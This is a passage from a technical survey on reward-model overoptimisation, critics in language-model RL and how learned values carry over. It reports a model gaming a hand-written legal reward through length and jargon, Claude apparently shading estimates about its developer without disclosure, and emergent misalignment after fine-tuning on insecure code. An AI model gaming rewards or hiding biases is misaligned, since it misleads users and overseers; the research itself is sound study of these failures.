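Quality rises and then falls, as in the experiments, although the reward model never changes and has only one flaw.

*How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves a general bound on regret that depends on the same two quantities, the reward model's error on the labelled answers and a *coverage factor*. This factor is large when policies between the one that is best under the learned reward and the one that is best under the true reward often produce answers that are rare among those labelled. In the example, maximising the learned reward makes the worthless answers 10,000 times more common. If rewards lie in a fixed range, the error is bounded,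 but the coverage factor can be arbitrarily large. The theorem applies to policies penalised for their KL divergence from the original policy.

Allowing for errors in the reward model reduces the data coverage needed for a guarantee. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) compares a greedy policy, chosen as if the learned scores were correct, with a pessimistic one, chosen to allow for possible errors in them. The greedy policy's guarantee requires data that cover every policy that might be chosen, while the pessimistic policy's guarantee requires data that cover only the best policy. But using pessimism requires knowing in advance roughly how far the reward model could be from the truth, and a safe worst-case figure may be too crude to be useful.

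### When a few errors are enormous

Developers usually subtract from the reward a penalty proportional to the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one, to keep the two close. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether this works depends on how quickly errors in the reward become rarer as they get larger. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

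An error distribution is *heavy-tailed* if large errors become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Suppose that a policy wants to raise its average reward by at least 10 using only errors larger than t. It has to make such answers up to a share of 10/t of its output. This is how much KL divergence that takes:

| Error size t | Share of answers needed | KL if errors above t have probability 1/t³ (heavy tail) | KL if they have probability e⁻ᵗ (light tail) |
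|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can write almost the same answers as before, give a vastly overrated one once in 100,000 times, and gain 10 points of reward for almost no penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove that for any heavy-tailed reward, there are policies with an arbitrarily high average reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true quality is light-tailed, these policies end up no better than the original one. Training won't necessarily find them, and Kwa and colleagues think the KL divergence would more likely grow than vanish in ordinary training.

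If the tails are light, quality and error are independent, and quality has no upper limit, relaxing the penalty makes the true quality grow without limit. Without independence, light tails don't guarantee this, even if the errors are unbiased. Suppose quality is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the reward model is exactly right about answers with quality below −1 or above 1. For the mediocre answers in between, it adds an error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. The very highest scores then come almost entirely from mediocre answers, because only those can receive a large error, and the average quality of the top-scoring answers returns to 0.

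*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) reaches similar conclusions about tails. Normally distributed errors cause only a weak effect. When errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than quality has, quality can fall as the score rises among the top scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that errors are independent of quality and constructs a case in which quality falls faster when the errors have a thinner tail. So we can't predict the outcome from the shape of the tail without also knowing how errors depend on quality.

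Kwa and colleagues tested two openly available reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, and found that their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for strings that the larger model would overrate. The best one scored only about 2 points above average, so using it in 1% of answers would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. It was also so improbable that using it that often would require a KL divergence of 13. These models therefore probably don't have the flaw described in the theorem, although the search covered a tiny part of all possible text.

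In Gao and colleagues' experiments, true scores nevertheless fell. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that a reward model's errors and an answer's quality are not independent, because features that cause the model to score an answer too highly, such as excessive length, may also make the answer worse.

### Accuracy on unfamiliar answers

Training a policy to maximise a reward model's score moves it away from the answers people have labelled, so it matters how quickly the reward model's accuracy drops on unfamiliar answers. Liu and colleagues collect several measurements of this drop, including a 2023 experiment by Levine and colleagues. In that experiment, a reward model agreed with people's choices in 72.3% of familiar comparisons, 70.3% when the prompts were translated into other languages, and 65.7% when some words of the answers were replaced with random ones. Guessing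 would give 50%, so the random words removed about 30% of the model's advantage over chance.

Another policy's style can have a similar effect. Lin and colleagues found in 2024 that DPO's implied scores generalise worse than an explicit reward model's when another language model writes the answers, with accuracy up to 7% lower. One possible reason is that a DPO score depends on the probability the trained language model assigns to each word, which varies with style as well as quality.

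More recent reward models still have trouble with style. *RMGAP* (2026) tests them on sets of four answers to a question, each in a different style, using prompts that each call for one of the four. For a question about armed robbery, for example, a terse legal definition suits one prompt, while a chatty explanation suits a prompt that mentions a workshop for teenagers. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B chose correctly in 70.0% of pairs. Two related models built on Llama 3.1 show some progress, as the older one scored 64.7% and its successor scored 68.0%.

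Fixed test sets may also miss many failures because they cover few prompts. In *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead search a large pool of unlabelled prompts for the cases where two reward models disagree most, and have a trusted judge decide only those. At least one model must be wrong in each case, so few labels are wasted. But the method can't find errors that both models share.

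A reward model's accuracy on typical pairs, even when measured accurately, may be a poor guide to what happens under optimisation. Liu and colleagues report that accuracy on RewardBench, a widely used test, had little or no correlation with how well reward models picked the best of n answers. Others have found that training with a moderately accurate reward model sometimes produces a better language model than training with a more accurate one. Barto and Dietterich's point about fitting applies here too, since accuracy counts all pairs equally, while the result of a search depends on the few answers the reward model scores highest.

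### Scores or written judgements

The reward models so far are *scalar*, which means that they output only a number. A *generative* reward model writes out its reasoning before it gives a verdict. In the comparisons that Liu and colleagues collect, both kinds start from the same language model and choose among sampled answers to a problem. These are four of the results, some of them read off graphs:

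| Problems | Similar to the training data? | Correct with scalar model | Correct with generative model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | Yes | 80% | 87% |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Yes | 30% | 33% |
| Physics (GPQA) | No | 64% | 73% |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | No | 62% | 66% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that generative models usually generalise better, but the nine comparisons they list support this only weakly. The generative models' average advantage was 5.4 percentage points on unfamiliar problems and 4.7 on familiar ones, so it was only slightly larger outside the training data. Generative models are also slower and cost more to run.

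Reasoning doesn't help a reward model much if it lacks the facts. *OPENREWARD* (Hu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on long, factual answers about encyclopedia topics, science and medicine. In each pair, a language model had written one answer with a reference document and the other without it. A scalar model with 27 billion parameters chose the answer written with the document 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. A generative model with 7 billion parameters did so 54.2% of the time, and further training on 27,000 similar pairs raised this to 68.0%. A model of the same size that was trained on these pairs and could also look things up reached 91.3%.

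Looking things up evidently made a large difference, but all these test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. On two tests from other sources, the tool-using model's accuracy was 78.5%, compared with 78.1% for a generative model without tools.

### What carries over

Some learned judgements do transfer to new subjects. Su, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *RM-OPD*, trained copies of a generative reward model on one subject each and tested them on all three:

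| Extra training | Safety | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 86.6% | 86.8% |
| Mathematics only | 68.9% | 96.4% | 91.6% |
| Code only | 68.0% | 94.0% | 93.4% |
| Safety only | 82.2% | 92.6% | 93.8% |

Training on mathematics improved judgements about code, and training on code improved judgements about mathematics. Training on safety improved judgements about code slightly more than training on code did, which suggests that part of the gain comes from a general skill of comparing answers. But training on mathematics or code made judgements about safety worse. A proof or a program is either right or wrong, while judging safety also requires considering what the user intends and when to refuse.

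Liu and colleagues describe a similar pattern for a reward model that scores individual steps of a solution. After training on mathematics, it also worked in physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history. In another study, reward models trained only on easy mathematics problems helped language models solve harder ones. Using them to weight the votes among sampled answers gave results 8–10% better than a simple majority vote. RL with such a reward model reached 34.0% on the full range of problems, compared with 31.4% for imitating solutions to easy and hard problems alike.

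Transfer of this kind probably depends on the underlying language model. Liu and colleagues had ten language models judge solutions to mathematics and coding problems, and the models that were better at solving such problems were generally also better at judging solutions. GPT-4o was an exception, since it was much better at judging solutions than at solving problems.

### Looking like a lawyer

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a reward that had almost nothing to do with quality. The reward was a weighted sum of the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, and it ignored whether the answer was right. They wrote it by hand, so it was not a learned reward model.

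During training, this score rose from −0.5 to 1.7. The true reward, which was 1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer, stayed near 0. On 320 test questions, the share of correct answers fell from 50.0% to 7.2%.

The true reward stayed flat despite this collapse because the model had been close to guessing. Before training, 50% of its answers were right, 40% were wrong and 10% gave no verdict, for an average reward of 0.10. Afterwards, 7.2% were right and 3.7% were wrong, for an average of about 0.04. The model had mostly stopped giving verdicts because its answers had grown to the length limit, which cut off the verdict that was supposed to come last. Sahoo and Shenk can't yet tell whether the model also learned to avoid giving verdicts, which they could test by allowing longer answers.

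In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the true score rose at first because their reward models had learned something about quality. Here there was nothing to gain at the start. A small KL penalty during training did not prevent the failure. A learned reward model would have the same weakness to the extent that people choose answers for their length or authoritative tone. Liu and colleagues cite work in which language models trained on human feedback raised their rewards by writing longer answers.

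### Penalties, ensembles and fresh labels

A KL penalty limits how far a policy can move from its starting point, but it doesn't improve the direction of that movement. When Gao and colleagues varied the penalty, they found that the true score depended only on the KL divergence the policy had reached. The penalty therefore worked like early stopping, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. Aouad and colleagues' rule roughly indicates when to stop, but it requires measuring constants for each task.

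Capping the reward protects against enormous errors more effectively than a KL penalty does, because a bounded reward can't have a heavy tail. But a cap can do harm where extreme outcomes matter. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a share-trading agent that would no longer distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

An *ensemble* is a set of reward models trained separately. If three of them give an answer scores of 10, 0.3 and 0.5, a cautious policy can use the lowest, and the answer is no longer attractive. Liu and colleagues report that ensembles reduce overoptimisation but don't eliminate it. Ensembles fail where their models share a mistake, as pairs of value networks do. Reward models trained on the same comparisons are likely to share many mistakes, such as a preference for long answers.

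Fresh labels deal with the problem more directly, because people can judge the very answers that the policy has started to write. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit from their RL formula. If a policy covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each round, the true score becomes

R = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With α = 1, β = 0.25 and d = 4, the score is 2.6 in one round and 4 in four rounds. This calculation, which Gao and colleagues did not test, assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. It must fail for large k, because otherwise the score could grow without limit.

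The choice of which answers people label also matters. Labels on the current policy's answers give little information about the answers it will write after the next round of training. *How to post-train on a surrogate* therefore considers a set of rewards that might be true, and chooses answers to label that cover the policies that any of these rewards would lead to. This keeps the coverage factor small if the true reward is close to one in the set.

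More labels do not help if the labels are wrong. Gao and colleagues treated the large reward model as correct by definition, so their curves leave out the difference between what people choose and what they want. People may choose an answer because it looks correct, or reward a promising step as though it were the goal. Optimisation can also make people's choices less reliable. Liu and colleagues cite a study by Wen and colleagues in which training on human feedback made language models more persuasive, so that people accepted wrong answers more often.

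## Value models inside language-model training

An answer to a mathematics problem can run to thousands of words, and a reward model's single score doesn't show which words made the answer right or wrong. A critic estimates the chance of success at every point in the answer. The first language models trained on human feedback used a critic, many later systems did not, and in 2026 several research groups tried to reintroduce it.

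### Writing as a sequence of decisions

In text generation, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, and an action adds the next *token*, a word or part of a word. Every reward is 0 until the answer is finished, when a checker or a reward model gives it a single reward. If that reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and γ is 1, the value of a partial answer is the probability that this language model will complete it correctly.

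Each state contains the whole text so far, so two answers that diverge never reach the same state again. This removes TD's main statistical advantage, which is pooling data from attempts that pass through the same state. Any pooling has to come from the network giving similar texts similar values. Critics therefore lose little by training on plain Monte Carlo returns, as most of the critics below do.

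PPO uses the critic's estimates to calculate an advantage for each token, which is how much better or worse the token is than the policy's average choice at that point. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely.

### Four answers to one problem

Suppose a language model writes four answers to a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. *Group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO) uses the group's average reward, 0.25, in place of a critic. The right answer's reward is 0.75 above the average, and each wrong answer's is 0.25 below. The original version also divides these differences by the rewards' standard deviation, 0.43, which gives 1.73 and −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same number. If all four answers are right, or all four are wrong, every number is 0 and the model learns nothing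 from the problem.

Now suppose that one of the wrong answers began well. A perfect critic would allow the following distinctions:

| Part of the wrong answer | Value before | Value after | Credit from the group average | Credit from the change in value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sets up the right equation | 0.25 | 0.60 | −0.25 | +0.35 |
| Divides by something that can be 0 | 0.60 | 0.05 | −0.25 | −0.55 |
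| States the result | 0.05 | 0 | −0.25 | −0.05 |

The last column is the credit PPO uses when its parameter λ, which works like the λ in TD(λ), is 0. When λ is 1, the credit is the final reward minus the value before the step, which gives −0.25, −0.60 and −0.05. The mistake still gets the most negative credit. The good first step now gets negative credit too, but it gets positive credit in answers that begin the same way and succeed.

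With λ = 1, a bad critic makes training noisier but doesn't change its objective. *Le Critique* (Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison, 2026) explains that this holds only if the critic's estimate doesn't depend on the token the model is about to write. Subtracting the estimate then shifts the credit of every possible next token by the same amount, and because the tokens' probabilities add up to 1, these shifts cancel on average. So, unlike with a reward model, the policy gains nothing by writing text that the critic overrates. With λ below 1 this protection weakens, because the credit includes the critic's estimates of later states, which do depend on the token.

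### Why critics fell out of use

A critic is usually about as large as the language model. In the *VinePPO* experiments (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024), the critic needed 112 GB of extra memory for a model with 7 billion parameters, and its estimates were poor.

Their alternative, VinePPO, relies on a language model's ability to restart from any partial text. At each step of an answer, it samples nine continuations and uses the share that end correctly as the value. Everything else is the same as in PPO. To check both kinds of estimate, Kazemnejad and colleagues sampled 256 continuations from each step and counted an estimate as correct if it was within 0.05 of the share that ended correctly. The accuracy of PPO's critic rose slowly during training to 65%, while VinePPO's estimates were correct 70–90% of the time. For most of training, the critic was close to chance at picking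 the best of five possible next steps.

Nine continuations also give only a crude estimate of the value. If the true value is 0.5, the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9, and both count as wrong. So most of VinePPO's correct estimates must come from steps where success or failure was already nearly certain.

The critic explained 70–90% of the variation in returns, a good fit by the usual measure. A network can achieve this by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones and promising answers from hopeless ones, even if it cannot compare two similar next steps. The critic's errors also grew towards the end of an answer. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that it memorised typical openings and generalised badly to later steps, which vary more.

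VinePPO's sampling made each round of training up to five times slower for a 1.1-billion-parameter model and up to twice as slow for a 7-billion-parameter one. It still matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the smaller model and two thirds for the larger. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) cautions that feeding a text back into a model may not reproduce its original internal state exactly, so the estimates are unbiased only for continuations sampled after the text is fed back in.

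Some of the critics' failures had simpler causes. Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, traced one to the common practice of starting the critic as a copy of the reward model. A reward model learns to score complete answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so its scores rise as an answer goes on. Every token therefore seems to improve the answer, and the error adds up most for early tokens. In their experiments, the language model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell.

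The other cause was PPO's usual setting of λ = 0.95. With this setting, the final reward's weight in a token's target falls by 5% for each token between the two. The weight is 0.6% a hundred tokens before the end and about 5 × 10⁻²³ at a thousand. At these distances, the critic learns almost entirely from its own predictions.

Yuan and colleagues' method, VC-PPO, first trains the critic on complete answers from a fixed policy. It then uses λ = 1 for the critic's targets and a lower λ for the policy's advantages. These are the results on AIME, a mathematics competition for strong school students, with answers of up to about 8,000 tokens:

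| Method | Correct on AIME |
|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6% |
| GRPO | 35.8% |
| Critic trained beforehand, λ = 1 for critic and policy | 29.4% |
| Critic trained beforehand, λ = 1 for critic and 0.99 for policy | 41.9% |

At twice the length, VC-PPO reached 48.8% and GRPO 38.9%. Small changes in λ have large effects in long answers. Venkatraman and colleagues compared λ = 1 with λ = 0.999888 and got clearly better results with the lower setting, which leaves 40% of the reward's weight at the start of an 8,192-token answer.

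Training with a critic has continued to cause problems. In *LightningRL* (March 2026), Hu, Jin and colleagues trained a diffusion language model, which fills in many tokens of a block at once, to be both fast and accurate. The model solved 88.9% of a set of school mathematics problems before this training, 90.3% after training without a critic, and 80.7% after training with one. They conjecture that the text changes too abruptly from step to step for a critic to estimate values accurately, so that accumulated errors flip the sign of many advantages. But their critic used λ = 1, where errors at later states cancel out, so accumulation can't be the explanation. The result comes from one comparison on an unusual kind of model, and they leave a closer study to future work.

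### A critic that reasons first

In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied the critic's accuracy separately from the rest of training. They kept the policy fixed, so the correct values did not change, and trained critics to predict how often the policy would succeed. They used critics of five sizes, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and trained each size ten times with different random seeds. They then tested the critics on 14,190 partial answers, estimating the true value of each from 16 continuations.

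Conventional critics, which output a number directly, had about the same error at every size, and that error varied sharply from seed to seed. Neither moving targets nor bootstrapping can explain this, because the policy was fixed and the targets were observed results.

They then trained *generative* critics, which write out their reasoning, as some reward models do, and then rate the chance of success with a whole number from 0 to 10. A critic that gives the estimate v for an answer with the result r receives a reward of 1 − (r − v)². The average reward is highest when v equals the true probability of success, so the training objective is the same as in regression with squared error, but the critic does more computation before it answers.

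The generative critics were more accurate at every size, improved as they grew, and varied much less between seeds. Their advantage was larger on problems unlike those they had trained on:

| Test problems | Difference from training | Squared error, conventional | Squared error, generative | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | None | 0.067 | 0.053 | 20% |
| MATH500 | Mild | 0.131 | 0.080 | 39% |
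| AIME 2024 | Moderate | 0.052 | 0.025 | 53% |
| GPQA (science) | High | 0.058 | 0.030 | 49% |

Both kinds of critic had smaller errors on AIME than on familiar problems, but the policy rarely solves AIME problems, so most of the true values there are probably close to 0 and easy to guess. Comparing the two kinds of critic on the same problems is more informative than comparing errors across problem sets.

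For training a policy, ranking possible next steps matters more than the average error. Shan and colleagues had both critics pick the best of several continuations:

| Number of options | Chance | Conventional critic | Generative critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 60% | 71% |
| 4 | 25% | 39% | 49% |
| 8 | 12.5% | 20% | 33% |

Even the better critic picked the wrong one of eight about two thirds of the time.

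The gain in the finished language model was modest. After 200 training steps, its average accuracy on six sets of mathematics problems was 51.9% with the generative critic, 50.4% with VC-PPO and 50.2% with GRPO. Shan and colleagues ran VC-PPO and GRPO three times each, with averages of 50.9% and 50.0%, but report only one run with the generative critic. VC-PPO's best run reached 51.2%, so the generative critic's lead could be partly due to chance. Most of the lead came from two of the six sets, AIME 2024 and AMC 2023.

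Each step also took 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. Including the preparation of the critic, the total was about 4.5 times GRPO's. The methods were trained for the same number of steps, not with the same amount of computation, so we can't tell from the experiment whether the critic is a better use of computation than more GRPO training. Shan and colleagues report, though, that the older methods had stopped improving while theirs was still getting better. They also calculate that judging fewer points in each answer would reduce the computation needed.

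### Whose chance of success?

A strong language model without special training can be a worse critic than a small model trained for the task. Shan and colleagues asked GPT-5 to estimate the chance that the policy, a model with 8 billion parameters, would succeed from a partial answer. GPT-5's typical error was 0.36, compared with 0.23 for their trained critic, which was no larger than the policy.

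GPT-5 can often tell whether a partial answer is right. But the answer's value also depends on the policy, the model that will continue it, just as the corridor's squares were worth less to an agent that chose its moves by coin toss. A half-finished proof may be easy for GPT-5 to complete and nearly hopeless for a much smaller model. GPT-5's typical error was 0.40 when it wasn't told the policy's size and average success rate. Providing this information helped GPT-5 but made little difference to the trained critic, which had already learned from thousands of results what this policy could do.

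Training the value model alongside the policy is the conventional way to keep up with the policy's changing abilities. *V₀* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) instead describes the policy to the value model as part of its input. The description is a list of problems the policy has tried, with a 1 or 0 for each result, and the model predicts the policy's chance of success on a new problem. When the policy improves, the list changes and the value model's weights stay the same.

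A network given a list like this can predict fairly well from the policy's overall strength alone, without using the new problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore added a loss that compares two problems for the same policy, so that its overall strength cancels out. In the first pass through the training problems, V₀ ranked a solved problem above a failed one about 89% of the time for each of three policies. An ordinary value model, which had to learn as the policy trained, did so between 64% and 73% of the time. Over all of training, the difference was much smaller, and for one policy it almost disappeared.

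V₀ makes its prediction before the policy has written anything, so it can't assign credit to steps. It can help decide how many answers to sample for a problem, or which of several language models should handle it. *V₀.₅* (2026) combines V₀'s predictions with the results of a few sampled answers, to replace the larger groups that GRPO needs.

The other answers in a GRPO group also carry information about the policy. On a task about predicting what programs do, Venkatraman and colleagues gave a critic the three other answers to the same problem, together with their rewards. This critic did better than the group average, while an ordinary critic did slightly worse. This information is safe to use because the other answers don't depend on the one the critic is evaluating.

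They also tried mixing the two estimates:

baseline = (1 − ρ) · average of the other answers + ρ · critic's value.

The weight ρ starts at 0 and rises if the critic helps predict the returns. This weighting did better than the critic alone on all four tasks, but it was still worse than the group average on Sudoku puzzles.

### One pass or many steps?

Shan and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that reasoning should help a critic. A conventional critic passes the text through a fixed number of layers and outputs a value. Some calculations, such as running a long computer program, take many steps that each depend on the result of the one before. These calculations may not fit into a fixed number of layers, however wide the layers are.

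The argument compares two classes of problem. TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and moderate size can solve. Earlier work showed that, under standard assumptions about numerical precision, one pass through a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. P contains the problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some power of the input's length. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) constructs decision problems in which calculating the best possible value is as hard as any problem in P. If P is larger than TC⁰, a conventional critic of any width must get some of these values wrong. A transformer that writes out intermediate steps can reuse its layers for every token, and with enough steps it can solve every problem in P.

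Most researchers believe that P is larger than TC⁰, but nobody has proved it. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that values are very hard to calculate for some specially constructed problems, but not necessarily for partial answers to school mathematics problems. It concerns exact values of the best policy, whereas a critic needs reasonable estimates for the current one. It describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, so it doesn't predict that a critic with 14 billion parameters will be no better than one with 0.6 billion on texts of ordinary length. Shan and colleagues note that the theory allows far more reasoning than is practical, and their critics wrote about 300 tokens per estimate.

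The Sudoku experiment in *Le Critique* is better evidence that critics lack computation. An ordinary critic did worse than the group average. The critic that Venkatraman and colleagues gave the solved grid did better than both, and the improvement was the largest in any of their tasks. A proper Sudoku puzzle determines its solution, so the solved grid adds no information and only saves the critic from solving the puzzle before judging a move.

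But critics that answer in one pass can also improve a good deal. *Start Classifying* (2026) changed only the loss, using the classification method that had helped value functions in Atari games, and got better value estimates and better language models. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TPPO*, changed how the critic builds up its estimate. They first checked whether an ordinary PPO critic could detect whether the chance of success had risen or fallen between two points in an answer. It was right 50.3% of the time at the start of training and 45.9% at the end, no better than chance.

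Their remedy uses Bayes' rule. Writing V as odds, V/(1 − V), each new token multiplies the odds of success by

P(token | the answer will succeed) / P(token | the answer will fail).

If V is 0.5 and the next token is twice as common in answers that succeed as in answers that fail, the odds of success double from 1 to 2 and V rises to 0.67. The TPPO critic outputs the logarithm of this factor for each token and adds up the results, still in a single pass. TPPO raised average accuracy on mathematics from PPO's 34.6% to 41.6% for a policy with 4 billion parameters, and from 37.5% to 45.9% for one with 8 billion. These gains are much larger than those from the generative critic, although the experiments used different data and baselines.

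The limited power of a single pass therefore can't be the only reason ordinary critics did so badly. Yet judging individual steps in one pass remained very hard. When Wang and colleagues trained both kinds of critic on the same fixed policy, their critic got the direction of change right only 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for an ordinary critic with the same loss.

Shan and colleagues' experiments don't isolate the effect of reasoning either, because their generative critic also differs from the conventional one in its output format, its training method and the hints it receives. A more direct test would be to train the same critic to give its score from 0 to 10 without writing anything first.

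## How values trained into a language model carry over to new situations

Critics and reward models help train a language model, but the finished model outputs only text, with no separate estimate of how good a situation is. Researchers therefore have to infer its values from its behaviour. It is harder to tell whether values inferred in one setting predict what the model does in another.

### Fitting a utility to forced choices

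Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They drew the pairs from a set of 500 outcomes and had the models answer only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders, because a model's answer can depend on which option comes first.

They then gave each outcome a *utility*, which is higher the more often the model chooses that outcome. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around a mean μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability that the model chooses x over y is

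P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. If μ(x) is 1 higher than μ(y) and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. This is close to the Bradley–Terry formula for reward models, but here the choices come from the language model instead of a person.

Such a fit fails if a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x, because no set of utilities can reproduce those choices. Mazeika and colleagues found that these cycles were rarer in larger models, falling below 1% of sampled triples for the largest. The fitted utilities also predicted held-out choices better for larger models. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

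One experiment tested whether the utilities behave like a value function. The researchers described 20 small processes in which two starting situations lead to a good or a bad ending with different probabilities. If the good ending is worth 1 and the bad ending 0, a start that leads to the good ending 70% of the time has a value of 0.7, and one that leads there 20% of the time has a value of 0.2. Larger models' utilities followed this pattern more closely. A forced choice therefore mixes how much a model values an outcome in itself with how much it values the outcome's consequences, as people's comparisons of short clips do.

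Some of the utilities were disturbing. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve U = a · ln N + b, where U is the utility a model assigns to N lives in a given country. If two countries have a = 1 and their values of b differ by 2.3, ten lives in the country with the lower b count as much as one life in the other, because ln 10 ≈ 2.3. By this method, GPT-4o valued one Japanese life about as much as ten American lives, although it may deny such a preference when asked directly.

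### Better versions of the same outcome

A utility function that fits one set of choices may not fit new ones. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested this on 100 of the same outcomes, with seven versions of each, ordered from worst to best. They compared every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. A model with coherent preferences should never choose a better version less often than a worse one against the same alternative.

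Averaged over 16 model configurations, this held in 59.5% of the series. The models could recognise the better versions, since they picked the better of two 97% of the time when they compared them directly. These are the results for models tested both with and without reasoning before the answer:

| Model | Series in the right order, without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
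| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 71.9% | 74.0% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

Reasoning helped every model except GLM-4.5. The medium-sized GPT-5.4 model did better than the largest, which counts against the claim that coherence rises with scale.

The test is very strict, though, because a model fails a whole series if it chooses one version 10 times out of 20 and the next version 9 times. Curves that only rise or only fall still explained 93% of the variation on average, so the models' preferences mostly followed a consistent trend but were unreliable from one version to the next. Reliability also varied by subject. When the models answered without reasoning, they put 68% of series about life and species in the right order, compared with 38% of those about personal freedom.

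*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar problem with amounts of money. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for a lamp and $20 for a clock, it should also estimate that they would pay $10 to swap the clock for the lamp. No single utility function could reproduce the models' answers to such questions. The questions were about another person's preferences, so the results show how answers depend on the form of the question but don't show what the models themselves value.

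### Preferences that don't work as incentives

Even when a model's choices are coherent, they may not affect anything else it does. Zhou and Ackerman (*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, 2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices. They then had each model write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a supposed competition in which winning would fund an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Other language models judged the texts without seeing the prompts.

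| Difference between the two prompts | How often judges preferred the first text |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome or low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best or not | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" or "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funding something harmful or nothing | 40.5% |

The first result is indistinguishable from chance. The other results show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges detected the difference. So a utility function can predict new choices of the same kind almost perfectly without indicating how well the model works.

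But some preferences do affect answers to other questions. Qureshi, summarising an interview with the AI safety researcher Owain Evans, describes a test in which a user asked Claude for the probability that the AI investment bubble would burst. Claude gave lower estimates when the user mentioned possibly investing in Anthropic, its developer, but not when the company was Google or OpenAI. Its answers did not disclose this bias.

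### A narrow lesson that spreads

Researchers can also test how values carry over by training a model on one narrow behaviour and then asking it about something else. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues *fine-tuned* GPT-4o, meaning they trained the finished model further, on a small dataset of code with deliberate security flaws. As Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) recount in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, the model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, which Betley's team called *emergent misalignment*. According to *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), matched control datasets did not have this effect, so fine-tuning on code can't by itself be the cause.

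*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2026) reports that experts in a preregistered survey failed to predict emergent misalignment. Wang and colleagues have since produced it with other datasets, with reinforcement learning, and in models that had never had safety training. The fine-tuning therefore does more than erase earlier safety training.

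Emergent misalignment can be rare. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, on bad medical advice. On Betley's eight test questions, 4.5% of its answers were both coherent and misaligned.

Every example of bad medical advice fits both "give bad medical advice" and "give harmful answers", so the training data don't determine which rule the model learns, as with the coin at the end of the level. Soligo and colleagues found that a model can learn the narrow rule, but they had to add a KL-divergence penalty to the training. The general rule fitted the training data better, was less sensitive to small changes in the network, and had more influence on the model's predictions of pretraining text. This may be why models learn the general rule in ordinary fine-tuning.

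### Characters, directions or distance?

One possible explanation is that fine-tuning mostly changes which kind of writer a language model imitates. In pretraining, the model learns to continue text by many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Suppose it initially assigns a 1% probability to the author being malicious, and a malicious author is ten times as likely as others to write each fine-tuning example. By Bayes' rule, three examples raise the probability to 91%. Fine-tuning doesn't literally apply this rule, but the calculation shows how a few narrow examples could change behaviour on every subject, since the model has already learned how malicious writers discuss other subjects.

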